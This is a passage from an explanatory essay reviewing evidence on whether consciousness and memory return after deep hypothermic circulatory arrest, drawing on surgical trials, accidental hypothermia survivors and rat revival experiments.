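| Died 16 days later; state of consciousness not reported | 1 |

This death rate is terrible by today's standards, but the figures for the return of consciousness are more encouraging. Of the 42 patients who survived the operation and whose state of consciousness was reported, 37 woke. It is hard to say why the other five did not. The cold itself might have injured their brains, or the cause might have been lack of oxygen, a stroke or the surgery.

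Nine of the 50 patients were cooled below 11.8 °C. Five of them recovered: four children and teenagers cooled to 10 to 11 °C, and a 39-year-old cooled to 4.2 °C. Two children died of heart failure during surgery. The other two patients were having brain surgery. A 52-year-old cooled to 6 °C died of bleeding that the surgeons could not control, and a 46-year-old cooled to 9 °C never woke.

The 39-year-old had lung cancer that had spread to the brain, and the surgeons removed most of the brain tumour. The Duke team described an "uneventful recovery", then a gradual decline as the tumour grew back, and the patient died four months after the operation. The team measured the 4.2 °C in the middle of the oesophagus, so the brain may have been warmer, and there is no record of how long the patient stayed that cold. But 4.2 °C is far below the temperatures at which the EEGs in this series went flat,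 so the brain was almost certainly electrically silent.

None of these patients had formal cognitive tests. Zafren and colleagues assume that a satisfactory or uneventful recovery meant a reasonably intact brain, and they note that the original paper mentions no brain injury in the 30 patients who woke and lived longer than 17 days. That is enough to conclude that the patient cooled to 4.2 °C regained consciousness, but we can infer very little about how much the patient remembered. Memory loss would also have been hard to separate from the effects of the tumour.

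### What tests find after surgery

Later studies looked at memory and thinking more carefully. For *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (2009), Percy, Widman and colleagues, including Dezhbod's surgeon, Elefteriades, studied people with mentally demanding jobs, reasoning that they would notice even a small loss. All the patients had had aortic surgery at Yale. Their arrests lasted 17 to 54 minutes, averaging 27, and the surgeons relied on cold alone to protect the brain, which received no blood. The researchers posted a 21-part questionnaire to the patients and to someone who knew each of them well, usually a spouse. A score of 1 meant much worse, 3 meant "not much change" and 5 meant much improved.

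The 29 patients who replied rated themselves 3.01 on average, and their informants rated them 3.00. The averages for 21 patients who had aortic surgery without an arrest were 3.09 and 3.03. Scores for memory and performance at work were also close to 3.

These results are reassuring, but they are opinions about change rather than test scores. Of the 45 patients who received the questionnaire, 16 did not reply, and patients who were struggling may have been less likely to do so. The spouses' agreement helps, because patients with brain injuries can be unaware of their own deficits.

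Formal tests before and after surgery find more problems. In the comparison that CTSNet summarises, new deficits appeared in 11 of 29 patients who had a circulatory arrest (38%) and 13 of 33 who did not (39%). If stopping the circulation had caused most of the damage, the first group should have done clearly worse. The length of the arrest also made no difference to the chance of a deficit.

A randomised trial provides a stricter comparison, because chance decides which patients have their blood flow stopped. Alain Vuylsteke and colleagues ran one with 74 patients who were having old clots removed from the arteries of their lungs. As HealthDay reported in 2011, 35 patients had their circulation stopped for up to 20 minutes at 20 °C, while the other 39 had antegrade perfusion, which keeps blood flowing to the brain. After 12 weeks, the perfused patients did no better on cognitive tests, including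 the Trail Making Test and a word-list learning test. A trial this small could miss a slight effect, and 20 °C would have silenced only some of the brains before blood flow stopped. But the trial is evidence that briefly stopping blood flow to a cold brain does no great harm to thinking.

The largest randomised trial, GOT ICE, assigned 282 patients at four American centres to deep cooling (20 °C or below), low-moderate cooling (20.1 to 24 °C) or high-moderate cooling (24.1 to 28 °C). All of them had antegrade perfusion, so the brain was meant to receive blood throughout. Among the 251 patients who completed the follow-up four weeks after surgery, overall cognitive change did not differ significantly between deep and high-moderate cooling, and low-moderate cooling was no worse than deep.

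Judging by the temperatures at which EEGs go flat, many of the deeply cooled brains were probably silent, while nearly all of those in the warmest group were probably active. If silence itself harmed the mind, the deeply cooled patients should have done worse than the warmest group, but they did not. They kept more of their memory for structured verbal material (p = 0.036), although one difference of this size could be due to chance because several abilities were compared.

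Brain scans in the trial also showed losses in grey matter volume, cortical thickness and the connections between regions, whatever the temperature. Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, studied the 170 patients whose arrests had lasted less than 20 minutes, a duration surgeons had long considered safe. About 40% had a cognitive deficit at four weeks: 22 of 59 after deep cooling, 23 of 55 after low-moderate cooling and 24 of 56 after high-moderate cooling.

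GOT ICE defined a deficit broadly, as a fall of at least one standard deviation in any of five cognitive scores. Scores vary from day to day even in healthy people. If an unchanged patient had a 5% chance of such a fall on each score, and the five were independent, 23% of unchanged patients would count as having a deficit. GOT ICE also had no comparison group of patients operated on without an arrest. In the study that CTSNet summarises, patients without an arrest had deficits at almost the same rate, 40%, so much of the decline may come from major heart surgery in general.

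Small strokes are another possible cause. *Advanced organ protection strategies in aortic arch surgery* describes a randomised pilot trial called DRAMA, which used a type of MRI that detects fresh injuries. New lesions appeared in 100% of patients cooled to about 26 °C with antegrade perfusion, compared with 45% of those cooled to about 20 °C with retrograde perfusion. The two groups differed in both temperature and direction of blood flow, so the trial can't separate their effects. Antegrade perfusion may wash debris into the brain's arteries, in which case the attempt to keep the brain supplied with blood would cause some of the damage.

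Longer arrests seem to be more dangerous, though the evidence is uneven. In 43 GOT ICE patients with complete scans and arrests of only 8 to 17 minutes, a longer arrest was associated with a greater loss of connectivity in the right frontal lobe. Reich, Uysal and colleagues, in *Neuropsychologic outcome after deep hypothermic circulatory arrest in adults*, note that children have had lasting cognitive deficits after prolonged arrests. In most of the long-term studies of children that McDevitt and colleagues reviewed, longer EEG silence was also associated with poorer development. But harder repairs usually require longer arrests, and the children may have been more ill to begin with, so the silence itself may not be the cause.

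Some patients survive very long circulatory arrests. *Neurologic Recovery after Prolonged Circulatory Arrest in Surgery for Aortic Dissection* describes a 62-year-old woman whose circulation stopped three times, for 91 minutes in total. Because the tubing was damaged, her brain got no retrograde perfusion during the last period, which lasted 59 minutes at an average body temperature of 22.5 °C. McCullough's formula gives a safe limit of about 17 minutes at that temperature, but her surgeons had packed her head in ice, so her brain was probably colder than her body. Four months later, tests found moderately impaired attention but otherwise normal thinking. She is only one patient, and doctors are more likely to write up a surprising recovery than an expected injury.

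McDevitt and colleagues reviewed 40 studies covering 3,287 patients. The share of patients with neurological problems after surgery, from confusion to paralysis, ranged from 0 to 21% across the studies, partly because researchers defined and looked for these problems differently. The results still fit the other evidence that patients usually regain consciousness and most of their abilities, though a substantial minority lose some of their abilities.

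### Memories from before the operation

A patient can lose the ability to learn new things but keep old memories, or the reverse. Someone who has forgotten their wedding might still learn a new list of words perfectly well. To find out whether the brain kept what it had stored before the shutdown, we have to test memories formed before it, such as the wedding.

The tests in these studies mostly measure new learning. In a typical test, the examiner reads out a list of words after the operation and asks the patient to repeat them, immediately and again after a delay. Comparing the score with one from before surgery shows whether the ability to learn has declined, but not whether the patient still has specific memories formed before the operation. None of these studies appears to have tested such memories.

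There is plenty of informal evidence that such memories survive. Dezhbod remembered the problem that had brought him to surgery. Percy and colleagues adapted a standard dementia questionnaire, which in its usual short form includes questions for informants about how well the patient remembers things like the birthdays and addresses of family and friends. Their patients also had jobs that depended on years of accumulated knowledge, and could hardly have been rated unchanged at work if they had lost much of it. Families would surely have noticed if patients had forgotten whole years of their lives.

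Small memory losses would be easier to miss, because few people could say which childhood memories they have lost. The most recent memories may be at greatest risk, because the brain takes hours or longer to stabilise a new memory, and the anaesthetic and the cold could interrupt that process.

A better study would be fairly simple. Researchers could show patients one set of pictures a week before surgery, another the day before and a third that morning, and record each patient's account of some events from earlier life. After surgery, they could test patients' memory of the pictures and events, and compare the results with those of patients who had similar surgery without an arrest. If the shutdown erased memories, the arrest group should remember less, and the age of the lost memories would indicate which were vulnerable.

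The evidence on personality is also indirect. The tests in these trials measured abilities such as memory and attention, and a person could keep those abilities but become more irritable or less affectionate. The spouses in the Yale study gave the most direct evidence, but they mainly answered questions about thinking and memory.

### The trial in patients who had bled to cardiac arrest

In planned surgery, the brain has a good supply of oxygen while it cools. Samuel Tisherman and his team at the University of Maryland tried to use profound hypothermia in a much worse situation, when bleeding from a gunshot or stab wound had stopped the heart. Surgeons usually can't repair such wounds before the brain is irreversibly damaged. *Safety and Feasibility of Emergency Preservation and Resuscitation for Cardiac Arrest* (Tisherman, 2019) puts survival with standard treatment below 5%.

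The technique, emergency preservation and resuscitation, cools the patient after the heart has stopped, to give the surgeon time. In the procedure described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Emergency Preservation and Resuscitation (EPR) for Cardiac Arrest From Trauma (EPR-CAT)*, doctors first open the chest and attempt a standard resuscitation. If that fails, they rapidly pump a large volume of ice-cold salt water into the aorta through a tube, aiming to bring the temperature at the eardrum, a stand-in for the brain's, below 10 °C. The surgeon then closes the wounds, and the team rewarms the patient with a heart-lung machine. Patients were eligible only if they lost their pulse after arriving at the emergency department or less than five minutes before, and had no signs of a brain injury.

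*Emergency preservation and resuscitation for cardiac arrest from trauma* (2022) cites experiments in which large animals recovered normal brain function after up to two hours without circulation. The team planned to treat ten patients and compare them with ten controls. Patients could have the new procedure if trained staff were available and could otherwise join the control group, so assignment was not random.

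*Endovascular resuscitation* describes hazards of the method. Cells can swell and become acidic during cold storage without blood, and cold stops blood from clotting properly, which is dangerous in someone who has just bled to cardiac arrest.

In late 2019, the press reported that doctors had put people into suspended animation for the first time. Popular Science's *Doctors placed gunshot victims in ‘suspended animation’ for the first time* added that the trial was testing feasibility and safety, and that the researchers hoped to publish results in late 2020. Tisherman had already reported to the US Army that September that the team had so far enrolled five treated patients and five controls, and that none had survived.

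All five treated patients died, which is weak evidence about whether the technique works. Even if it had doubled the survival rate from 5% to 10%, there would still be a 59% chance that all five would die. The team also took years to enrol even this many patients, and Tisherman reported that the reason was unclear.

Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, first posted in 2010 and last updated in December 2025, lists the trial as terminated, with a completion date of 21 November 2025. The stated reasons were slow enrolment, a low probability of benefit to patients and logistical difficulties. As of 2026, the 2019 figures appear to be the latest outcomes the team has made public, so no human is yet known to have survived the procedure.

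These deaths do little to weaken the evidence from planned surgery, because the trauma patients had lost a great deal of blood and their brains had gone without adequate circulation while still warm.

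## People who recovered from accidental hypothermia without a pulse

People who fall into icy water or collapse in the snow sometimes cool before they lose their circulation, as patients in planned surgery do, unlike the trauma patients in Tisherman's trial. Many are also young and healthy, without diseased arteries or hours of anaesthesia beforehand, so a good recovery helps show what an ordinary brain can withstand. But the cooling is unplanned, so rescuers often don't know when the heart stopped, and doctors take the first temperature wherever they can.

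After the heart stops, the brain gets no blood until someone starts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Chest compressions then keep a reduced flow of blood moving until a machine takes over. Many hospitals use extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a form of heart-lung machine that can support a patient for days. Most victims need it, because a very cold heart rarely restarts on its own. Podsiadło, Mendrala and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothermic cardiac arrest*, studied 156 Polish adults whose hearts had stopped from cold at 28 °C or below. Only 14 regained a heartbeat before the hospital began rewarming them, the coldest of them at 23.1 °C. The others had a median of two hours of CPR.

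### Four recoveries

In May 1999 Anna Bågenholm, a 29-year-old Swedish doctor training as a surgeon, was skiing near Narvik in Norway when she fell head first through the ice on a stream. She was trapped but found an air pocket and stayed conscious for about 40 minutes before her circulation stopped. It took another 40 minutes to cut her out. Her two companions, both doctors, began CPR, and rescuers continued it for two hours, including during a helicopter flight to Tromsø, until the hospital connected her to a heart-lung machine. Her heart beat again 35 minutes later.

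Most accounts give her temperature as 13.7 °C. *Survival from cardiac arrest at a core temperature of 14.0 °C* (Kano, Nagama and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was her blood temperature during afterdrop, a further fall in temperature that can follow rescue. Her rectal temperature had been 14.4 °C when she arrived.

Bågenholm woke ten days after the accident, paralysed from the neck down. She was angry with her colleagues for saving her, because she feared a life without dignity, and she later apologised to them. Her anger is decent evidence that much of her mind had come back, since she knew who these people were, understood what paralysis would mean and had views about what made a life worth living. She returned to work that October. *Resuscitation from accidental hypothermia of 13.7 degrees C with circulatory arrest* (2000), her doctors' report, describes a good physical and mental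 recovery. The lasting damage was outside the brain, in the nerves of her limbs, which Zafren and colleagues note took many years to recover.

The lowest core temperature from which anyone is known to have recovered after an accident is 11.8 °C, in a 27-month-old Polish boy. His heart was in asystole (no electrical activity), and nobody had seen it stop, so it is unknown how long he went without blood flow. He received 135 minutes of CPR before ECMO and recovered without significant neurological impairment. A two-year-old can tell doctors very little about what he remembers from before an accident, so his case is better evidence that consciousness can return than that memory can survive. Recovery may be possible from even lower temperatures, since patients whom surgical teams deliberately cooled to 9 °C and 4.2 °C later woke.

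*Heart rate monitored hypothermia and drowning in a 48-year-old man* (Lund, Torgersen and Flaatten, 2009) includes an unusual record of a patient's heart rate before cardiac arrest. He was wearing a chest band that sent his heart rate to a watch when his kayak capsized in a Norwegian fjord, in water at 3.5 °C. The rate rose briefly from 130 to 137 beats a minute, fell to 43 after about 11 minutes, then went up and down, probably as he struggled to get back into the kayak. After 38 minutes the variation stopped. Lund and colleagues think this was when he became unable to move, and that his heart stopped at about the same time or soon after.

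The helicopter crew estimated that they found him face down 21 minutes later. A single helper attempted CPR on a boat. Full CPR began 31 minutes after the presumed arrest and continued for another 90 minutes, until the hospital connected him to a heart-lung machine. His bladder temperature was 20.6 °C on arrival. His heart began beating steadily again 3 hours and 27 minutes after it had stopped. The times before the rescue are uncertain because the watch's software automatically "corrects" abnormal readings and may have failed to show that his heart had stopped.

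Doctors kept him sedated until the fifth day, and he then gradually regained consciousness. Lund and colleagues later gave him the same computerised tests three times. The scores below are z-scores, in which 0 is the average for healthy people of his age and sex, and −1 is one standard deviation below it.

| Test | Leaving intensive care | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor screening | −1.27 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
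| Short-term memory and forced choice | −1.24 | 1.08 | 0.42 |
| Spatial planning | −1.94 | −1.49 | −0.03 |

Lund and colleagues found mild to moderate cognitive problems when they tested him at three weeks. A year later his scores were normal and he was working as an engineer and kayaking again, a recovery that the first test alone would have missed.

Kano and colleagues' own patient was a 70-year-old woman who fell near her home in Sapporo and could not get up. The air temperature was about −10 °C. When the ambulance crew found her, her heart was in asystole, her pupils were dilated and her jaw was stiff. She had been without blood flow for an unknown time. Her rectal temperature at the hospital was 14.0 °C. While doctors were trying to connect her to ECMO, bleeding forced them to stop chest compressions, which left her without blood flow for about another 20 minutes. She regained consciousness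 on day 4 and went home on day 68, able to live independently.

Her temperature is also uncertain. Kano and colleagues measured it in the rectum because that was the quickest site to reach, and they warn that rectal readings may be higher than the true core temperature in profound hypothermia. The Duke team called rectal measurements generally unreliable.

### The boy who was under the ice for at least 147 minutes

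*Ice Water Drowning Survival After 147-Minute Submersion* (Bartoli, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-year-old boy who fell through the ice on a pond in Pennsylvania and was in asystole when rescuers found him. Bartoli and colleagues give his lowest temperature as 7 °C. They describe this as the lowest body temperature, and his submersion as the longest, that anyone in the medical literature has survived.

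According to CTSNet's summary of the case, the 7 °C was measured by pointing a no-touch infrared thermometer at his thigh, so it is not comparable with the Polish boy's 11.8 °C. Such a thermometer measures the heat radiated by the skin, and skin that has been in icy water for two hours will be close to the temperature of the water, however warm the organs are. *Accidental Hypothermia* (Brown 2012), a review for doctors, warns that infrared skin readings are often inaccurate in hypothermic patients. It recommends a probe in the lower third of the oesophagus for patients with a breathing tube, and notes that a probe touching the eardrum accurately reflects the brain's temperature if the ear canal is clear and well insulated. Bartoli and colleagues call the 7 °C a "peripheral" temperature in their abstract, but their title refers to "7 °C Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest", which suggests a brain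 at 7 °C.

The case of a 7-year-old girl may be a better guide to how cold the boy was. *Excellent Outcome With Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation After Accidental Profound Hypothermia* (2015) reports that she had been under icy sea water for at least 83 minutes and that her first recorded temperature, taken behind the nose, was 13.8 °C. The boy was under for nearly twice as long, so he could easily have been as cold or colder, but this is a guess based on one other child.

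The length of submersion is also an estimate. The boy left home at about 16:00 and rescuers pulled him out at 18:57, so the upper estimate is 177 minutes. Nobody saw him fall in, and his heart may have kept beating for a while afterwards, so the time without blood flow could be shorter. After the rescue, he had 69 minutes of CPR before ECMO.

His recovery was partial. He came off the ventilator on day 30 and went to a rehabilitation unit on day 59. Six months after the accident he could give short commands, stand without support, ride a tricycle and eat soft food, and he was relearning simple tasks. The abstract says that "the child recovered", which is true in the sense that he lived, woke and kept improving. The 8-year-old had clearly regained the capacity for consciousness, but he had lost much of what he could do before the accident, and six months was too early to know how much would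 return.

| Patient | Temperature and site | Time without blood flow | CPR before the machine took over | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bågenholm, 29 | 14.4 °C rectal; later 13.7 °C in the blood | About 40 minutes | 2 hours | Woke after 10 days; good mental recovery |
| Polish boy, 2 | 11.8 °C core | Unknown | 135 minutes | No significant neurological impairment |
| Norwegian kayaker, 48 | 20.6 °C bladder | About 21 to 31 minutes | 90 minutes | Normal test scores at a year |
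| Sapporo woman, 70 | 14.0 °C rectal | Unknown, plus about 20 minutes in hospital | Total not reported | Conscious on day 4; independent |
| Pennsylvania boy, 8 | 7 °C on the skin of the thigh | Unknown; under water 147 to 177 minutes | 69 minutes | Relearning simple tasks at 6 months |

### How often people survive

Doctors write up cases like these because they are extraordinary. *Sequela-free long-term survival of a 65-year-old woman* (Meyer, 2014) reports a full recovery after 8 hours and 40 minutes of cardiac arrest. Few journals would publish a report of another 65-year-old woman who arrived just as cold and died. Case reports can therefore prove that recovery is possible, but they would look much the same whether one victim in two recovered or one in a hundred. Estimating the recovery rate requires series that include every victim, whether or not they survived.

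Beat Walpoth and his colleagues in Switzerland published one of the best-known studies of such patients in 1997. According to Relias Media's summary, *Characteristics of Long-Term Survivors of Profound Accidental Hypothermia*, they reviewed the records of 234 people with accidental hypothermia and found 46 with a core temperature below 28 °C whose circulation had stopped. Doctors attempted extracorporeal rewarming in 32 of them, and 15 became long-term survivors. That is 47% of those 32 but 33% of all 46. The difference matters because doctors presumably didn't try to rewarm the patients who looked most hopeless.

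All 15 survivors had arrived with fixed, dilated pupils, which in a warm patient is a very bad sign. When they left hospital, 10 still had neuropsychiatric problems and 9 had neurological ones. Walpoth's team examined them again after an average of 6.7 years, with neuropsychological tests, an EEG and a brain scan. By then these problems had completely or almost completely gone, and nobody had a deficit from the hypothermia that impaired their quality of life. One patient had mild symptoms and a shrunken cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement.

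The University Hospital of North Norway, which treated Bågenholm, had much worse results at first. Between 1985 and 2013 it used extracorporeal rewarming on 34 people whose hearts had stopped from accidental hypothermia. None of the 10 treated before 1999 survived, but 9 of the 24 treated from 1999 onwards did. If the chance of survival had been the same throughout, there would have been only about a 2.5% chance of all nine survivors falling in the later period, so treatment probably did improve. However, 1999 was also the year Bågenholm was rescued. If the researchers divided the cases there because that was when patients began to survive, the comparison exaggerates the improvement. About three-quarters of the 34 patients died, which readers could not have guessed from the published rescues from Tromsø alone.

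The odds are worse for drowned children. In a national study of 160 who were hypothermic and in cardiac arrest, summarised by 2 Minute Medicine, 73% died. Only 17 (11%) had a good neurological outcome a year later, and "good" included moderate disability.

Survival rates after hypothermic cardiac arrest vary widely because the victims differ. The international guideline *ELSO 2025 Narrative Guideline on the Use of ECMO for Accidental Hypothermia* (Cools, Swol and colleagues, 2025) cites survival of 37 to 85%, with a good neurological outcome in 80 to 90% of survivors. In one study of people found without signs of life after an unwitnessed arrest, 27% survived. Of those survivors, 83% had a good neurological outcome, which is about 22% of everyone in the study.

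Doctors can use the HOPE score (Hypothermia Outcome Prediction after Extracorporeal Life Support) to decide whom to rewarm. It estimates a patient's chance of survival from facts available at the hospital, including core temperature, blood potassium level, the length of CPR and how the person became cold. Cools and colleagues recommend extracorporeal rewarming if the estimate is 10% or more. The Sapporo woman's estimate was 40%, so her survival was less surprising than her temperature of 14.0 °C suggests. Kano and colleagues point out that the score leaves out the time without blood flow because it is usually unknown.

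Potassium is in the score because it leaks out of cells when their membrane pumps fail, so a very high level suggests that many cells have died. In the Norwegian series it was the only measurement that distinguished survivors from the rest, but it doesn't reliably predict an individual's outcome. The Sapporo woman had a level of 8.68 millimoles per litre, far above the normal maximum of about 5, and Kano and colleagues think that cold had disabled her cells' membranes without killing the cells. The 7-year-old girl's level was 11.3. Blood potassium also comes from the whole body, especially muscle, so it is a poor measure of cell death in the brain.

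### Fifteen people in the same cold water

The victims of a boating accident in Præstø Fjord, Denmark, are closer to an unselected sample than the patients in any of these series. In *Outcome of accidental hypothermia with or without circulatory arrest*, Wanscher, Agersnap and colleagues (2012) followed all 15 people involved, who were healthy, had a median age of 16, and went into salt water at 2 °C. One drowned, and seven kept their circulation and survived, with core temperatures as low as 23 °C. The other seven were in circulatory arrest when they came out of the water, with core temperatures of 15.5 to 20.2 °C (median 18.4 °C). For them, the median time from the accident to the start of ECMO was 226 minutes.

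All seven survived. They were healthy teenagers and adults treated by a well-organised hospital system, so the result wouldn't carry over to frail people found in unheated flats. The accident is useful evidence because nobody selected these seven for their good outcomes.

Six of the seven patients had a good outcome on a scale of functional independence, which covers tasks such as dressing, moving about and communicating. But all seven had some cognitive dysfunction, mild to moderate in six and severe in one. Magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a scan that measures chemicals in living tissue, found signs of poorly functioning neurons in five. Individual case reports that gave only the independence scores could have made six of these recoveries look excellent despite the cognitive problems.

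The Danish victims may have improved later, as the Swiss survivors did over years and the kayaker did within months. But all seven whose circulation stopped were harmed, which is hard to reconcile with the impression from the famous cases that people tend to recover unharmed. The seven who kept their circulation are an imperfect comparison group because they were mostly female and had a higher body mass index, which would have slowed their cooling. Comparing the two groups therefore can't separate the effects of circulatory arrest from those of getting colder.

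### Cooling before the heart stops

Cold protects the brain best if it comes before the heart stops. Someone who goes on breathing while they cool keeps supplying the brain with oxygen until it needs very little. If the person suffocates first, the damage begins while the brain is still warm. Later cooling can slow further injury but cannot undo that damage. Two people can therefore arrive at hospital with the same temperature and the same flat heart tracing but have very different prospects, depending on whether they cooled or suffocated first.

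Mads Gilbert, who led Bågenholm's resuscitation, attributed her recovery to the air pocket, which let her breathe for 40 minutes as she cooled. Cools and colleagues accordingly list cardiac arrest before cooling as a possible reason not to use ECMO. Another is burial in an avalanche for more than an hour with a blocked airway, because the victim has probably suffocated.

Drowning people generally suffocate before they cool, which may be why the drowned children did so badly. Tipton and Montgomery cite a conclusion that the risk of death or severe brain damage is nearly 100% after more than 25 minutes under water. Water below about 6 °C is an exception. A drowning person inhales some of it, and it may chill the lungs, the heart and the blood going to the brain, so that the brain cools faster than the rest of the body. This could happen only while the heart is still pumping.

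*Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and cardiopulmonary bypass in children* found that, among 11 children who needed a heart-lung machine after drowning, the survivors had been in colder water than those who died (a median of 11 °C against 22 °C) and for less time (15 minutes against 29). The two groups' body temperatures after rescue did not differ significantly. This roughly fits the idea that the speed of cooling matters more than the temperature eventually reached, but with 11 children it could easily be chance. Submersion made no detectable difference to survival in the North Norwegian series, perhaps because the water there is so cold or because there were so few patients.

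The recovery of Lund's kayaker is harder to explain. *Severe accidental hypothermia with rapid cooling preserved shivering and consciousness* (Hawley, Giesbrecht and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in water this cold usually cool by 2 to 4 °C an hour. At that rate he would have lost less than 3 °C in 38 minutes. The patient in that paper, also a kayaker, cooled at an estimated 10.6 °C an hour. Even at that rate, Lund's kayaker would have been at about 30 °C when his heart stopped. By the Q10 estimate, a brain at that temperature can go only about nine minutes without blood. His went two or three times as long, and he ended up with normal test scores.

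Perhaps he cooled unusually fast, or inhaled cold water just before the arrest, or his heart kept beating weakly after the watch stopped detecting it. The estimate may also be too strict for a fit man of 48. The 20.6 °C measured at the hospital can't resolve this, because he kept cooling after his heart stopped. Every temperature in the table of cases likewise applies only to the time of measurement, and the brain may have been much warmer when it lost its blood supply.

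### Was the brain silent?

The claim that these patients' brains were electrically silent is an inference, because none of them is known to have had an EEG before rewarming. Rescuers are busy with compressions, hospital teams are busy putting tubes into blood vessels, and an EEG would not change what they do. Lund and colleagues' patient had an EEG three months later, and Walpoth's survivors had theirs years later.

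The inference that these patients' brains were electrically silent is strong for the minutes without any blood flow. A cold brain takes longer than a warm one to lose electrical activity once its blood supply stops, but even the kayaker went about half an hour without effective CPR. During CPR, the inference depends on temperature. At 14 °C, most surgical patients have a flat EEG even while the bypass pump is circulating blood, so Bågenholm's brain and the Sapporo woman's were probably silent throughout the compressions. At 20.6 °C, with compressions supplying some oxygen, the kayaker's brain may still have been active.

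*CPR-induced consciousness in hypothermic cardiac arrest* (Migiel, Darocha and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who responded to rescuers while he had no pulse of his own. Police pulled the 57-year-old from a mountain river in Poland on a November morning. His heart went into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered quivering that pumps no blood, and his temperature, measured at the eardrum, was 24.2 °C. During chest compressions in the ambulance, he opened his eyes, looked at the rescuers and tried to stand up. When they asked if he could hear them, he nodded. The rescuers paused compressions several times to check for a pulse but never found one, and an ultrasound scan confirmed that his heart was still fibrillating.

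He left intensive care on the fourth day in good neurological condition and remembered nothing of the resuscitation. The rescuers had given him ketamine, an anaesthetic, and his blood sugar was extremely low, so the memory gap has several possible causes. His case shows that good chest compressions can keep a brain at 24 °C working well enough to understand a question. He is not an example of consciousness surviving a shutdown, because his brain kept working for much of the time his heart was stopped.

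Temperature alone does not determine whether a person is conscious. Cools and colleagues' guideline classes patients below 28 °C as unconscious, but Hawley and colleagues' kayaker was awake and shivering with a rectal temperature of 22.9 °C. His brain may have been warmer than his rectum. A reported temperature in the low twenties is therefore not enough to conclude that a patient's brain was silent.

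### What a better case report contains

Many case reports give the outcome as a Cerebral Performance Category, a scale from 1 to 5 on which 1 means good brain function and 5 means death or brain death. Someone in category 1 is awake and able to live and work normally, perhaps with minor deficits. The Sapporo woman was in category 1, and she gave written consent for her case to be published, which is slight further evidence of her recovery. But a person could have lost ten years of memories, or become less affectionate towards their family, and still score 1.

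The kayaker's tests were much more thorough, but they measured how well he could do new tasks, not how well he remembered his past. His phone log shows that he called for help several times from the water. After 14 minutes he reached a friend and, barely able to speak, managed to say "kayak" and the name of the place. He was conscious and thinking clearly enough to save his own life, yet he has no memory of the accident. Either his brain never stored the experience properly, or the cardiac arrest and the weeks of illness destroyed the memory while it was still being stabilised. His knowledge of engineering, acquired over decades, survived well enough for him to do his job.

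Kriz, Piantino and colleagues (2017), in *Pediatric Hypothermic Submersion Injury and Protective Factors Associated with Optimal Outcome*, could compare their patient before and after his accident. The six-year-old boy's family was on a river in summer when their boat capsized. He spent about 30 minutes in a life jacket in an air pocket under the hull, in water at about 13 °C, and was conscious at first. Rescuers lost sight of him for about 10 minutes while they helped others, then found him under water in asystole. He had 102 minutes of CPR. The emergency doctor had stopped CPR, expecting him to die, when staff noticed he had a heart rate of 54 and a measurable blood pressure.

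School records show that he was in a programme for gifted children before the accident. On day 5 he repeated himself, made simple arithmetic mistakes and confabulated (filled gaps in his memory with things that had not happened). He didn't remember the accident. By day 10 his vocabulary and memory for sequences were superior and his delayed recall of words was average, but he processed information slowly. At six months his processing speed had risen to low average, his parents' answers to a behaviour questionnaire raised no concerns, and his school achievement was back to its level before the accident.

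The school records showed Kriz and colleagues that an average score might be a decline for this child. The achievement results are also evidence about his older memories, because he could not have matched his earlier level so soon if he had forgotten how to read or add. Repeated testing showed which problems faded, and the questionnaire gave some information about his temperament. The report includes no test of whether he remembered particular events from before that summer, such as a birthday or a holiday, which his family could easily have checked against photographs.

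This boy was also less cold than the others. The first temperature the hospital could obtain was 28.8 °C, at which most surgical patients still have continuous brain activity. If his brain activity stopped, the cause was probably lack of oxygen.

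## Animals cooled until the heart stops, then revived

Most of the human evidence about old memories is incidental, but experimenters can test memory directly in animals. They can teach a rat or a pig a task, cool it until its heart stops, revive it and test it on the same task. They can also compare it with trained animals that were not cooled, to distinguish damage from ordinary forgetting. However, an animal can't describe its past, and remembering the way through a maze is much simpler than remembering a childhood.

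As with patients, remembering a lesson from before the arrest (retention) shows that a memory lasted through it, but learning something new afterwards does not.

### Rats just above freezing

In the 1940s, physiologists generally believed that a rat cooled to about 15 °C was dead, because its breathing and heartbeat stopped around then. Radoslav Andjus, a physiologist in Belgrade, didn't know this. According to Phaedra and de Wolf, in *Small Animal Whole Body Cryopreservation*, an air raid had destroyed his university's library, and he went ahead and revived rats from 0 to 2 °C. (Phaedra and de Wolf write about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them.)

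Andjus later worked in London with the biologist Audrey Smith and with James Lovelock, who built the equipment for rewarming. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Physiology of Induced Hypothermia* (1956) summarizes a film they made of the procedure. Andjus shut a rat in a two-litre jar and put the jar in a refrigerator. As the rat used up the oxygen and breathed out carbon dioxide, it lost the ability to keep itself warm, and after two hours it was limp and unconscious at 18 °C. He then packed it in crushed ice. It stopped breathing just below 15 °C, and its heart stopped soon afterwards. It went an hour without breathing, by which time its colon had cooled to almost 0 °C.

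Andjus initially tried to revive the rats by putting them straight into a hot bath, but they died. He and Smith suspected that the outer tissues had warmed and needed oxygen before the heart could supply any. So he warmed the heart first, by pressing a hot spatula to the chest while pumping air into the nostrils. About 20% of the rats survived long-term. A focused lamp raised this to 68%, and with Lovelock's microwave generator, all 25 rats in one group survived long-term. In the film, the rat's heart was beating regularly after 15 minutes of microwaves, and the rat took its first breath while its colon was still at 20 °C.

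Smith and a colleague, Goldzveig, later used microwaves to warm 104 rats, and 78 survived long term, short of the earlier perfect result. They also revived all 12 rats in another group by warming their whole bodies with carefully placed bench lamps, so warming the heart first was not essential after all.

Andjus measured how long the rats could stay in this state. He cooled six groups of ten rats to 0–1 °C and timed how long each rat spent below 15 °C before he began to warm it.

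| Time below 15 °C | Rats that recovered completely, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 60 to 70 minutes | 10 |
| 70 to 80 minutes | 6 |
| 80 to 90 minutes | 4 |
| 90 to 100 minutes | 3 |
| 100 to 110 minutes | 1 |
| 110 to 120 minutes | 0 |

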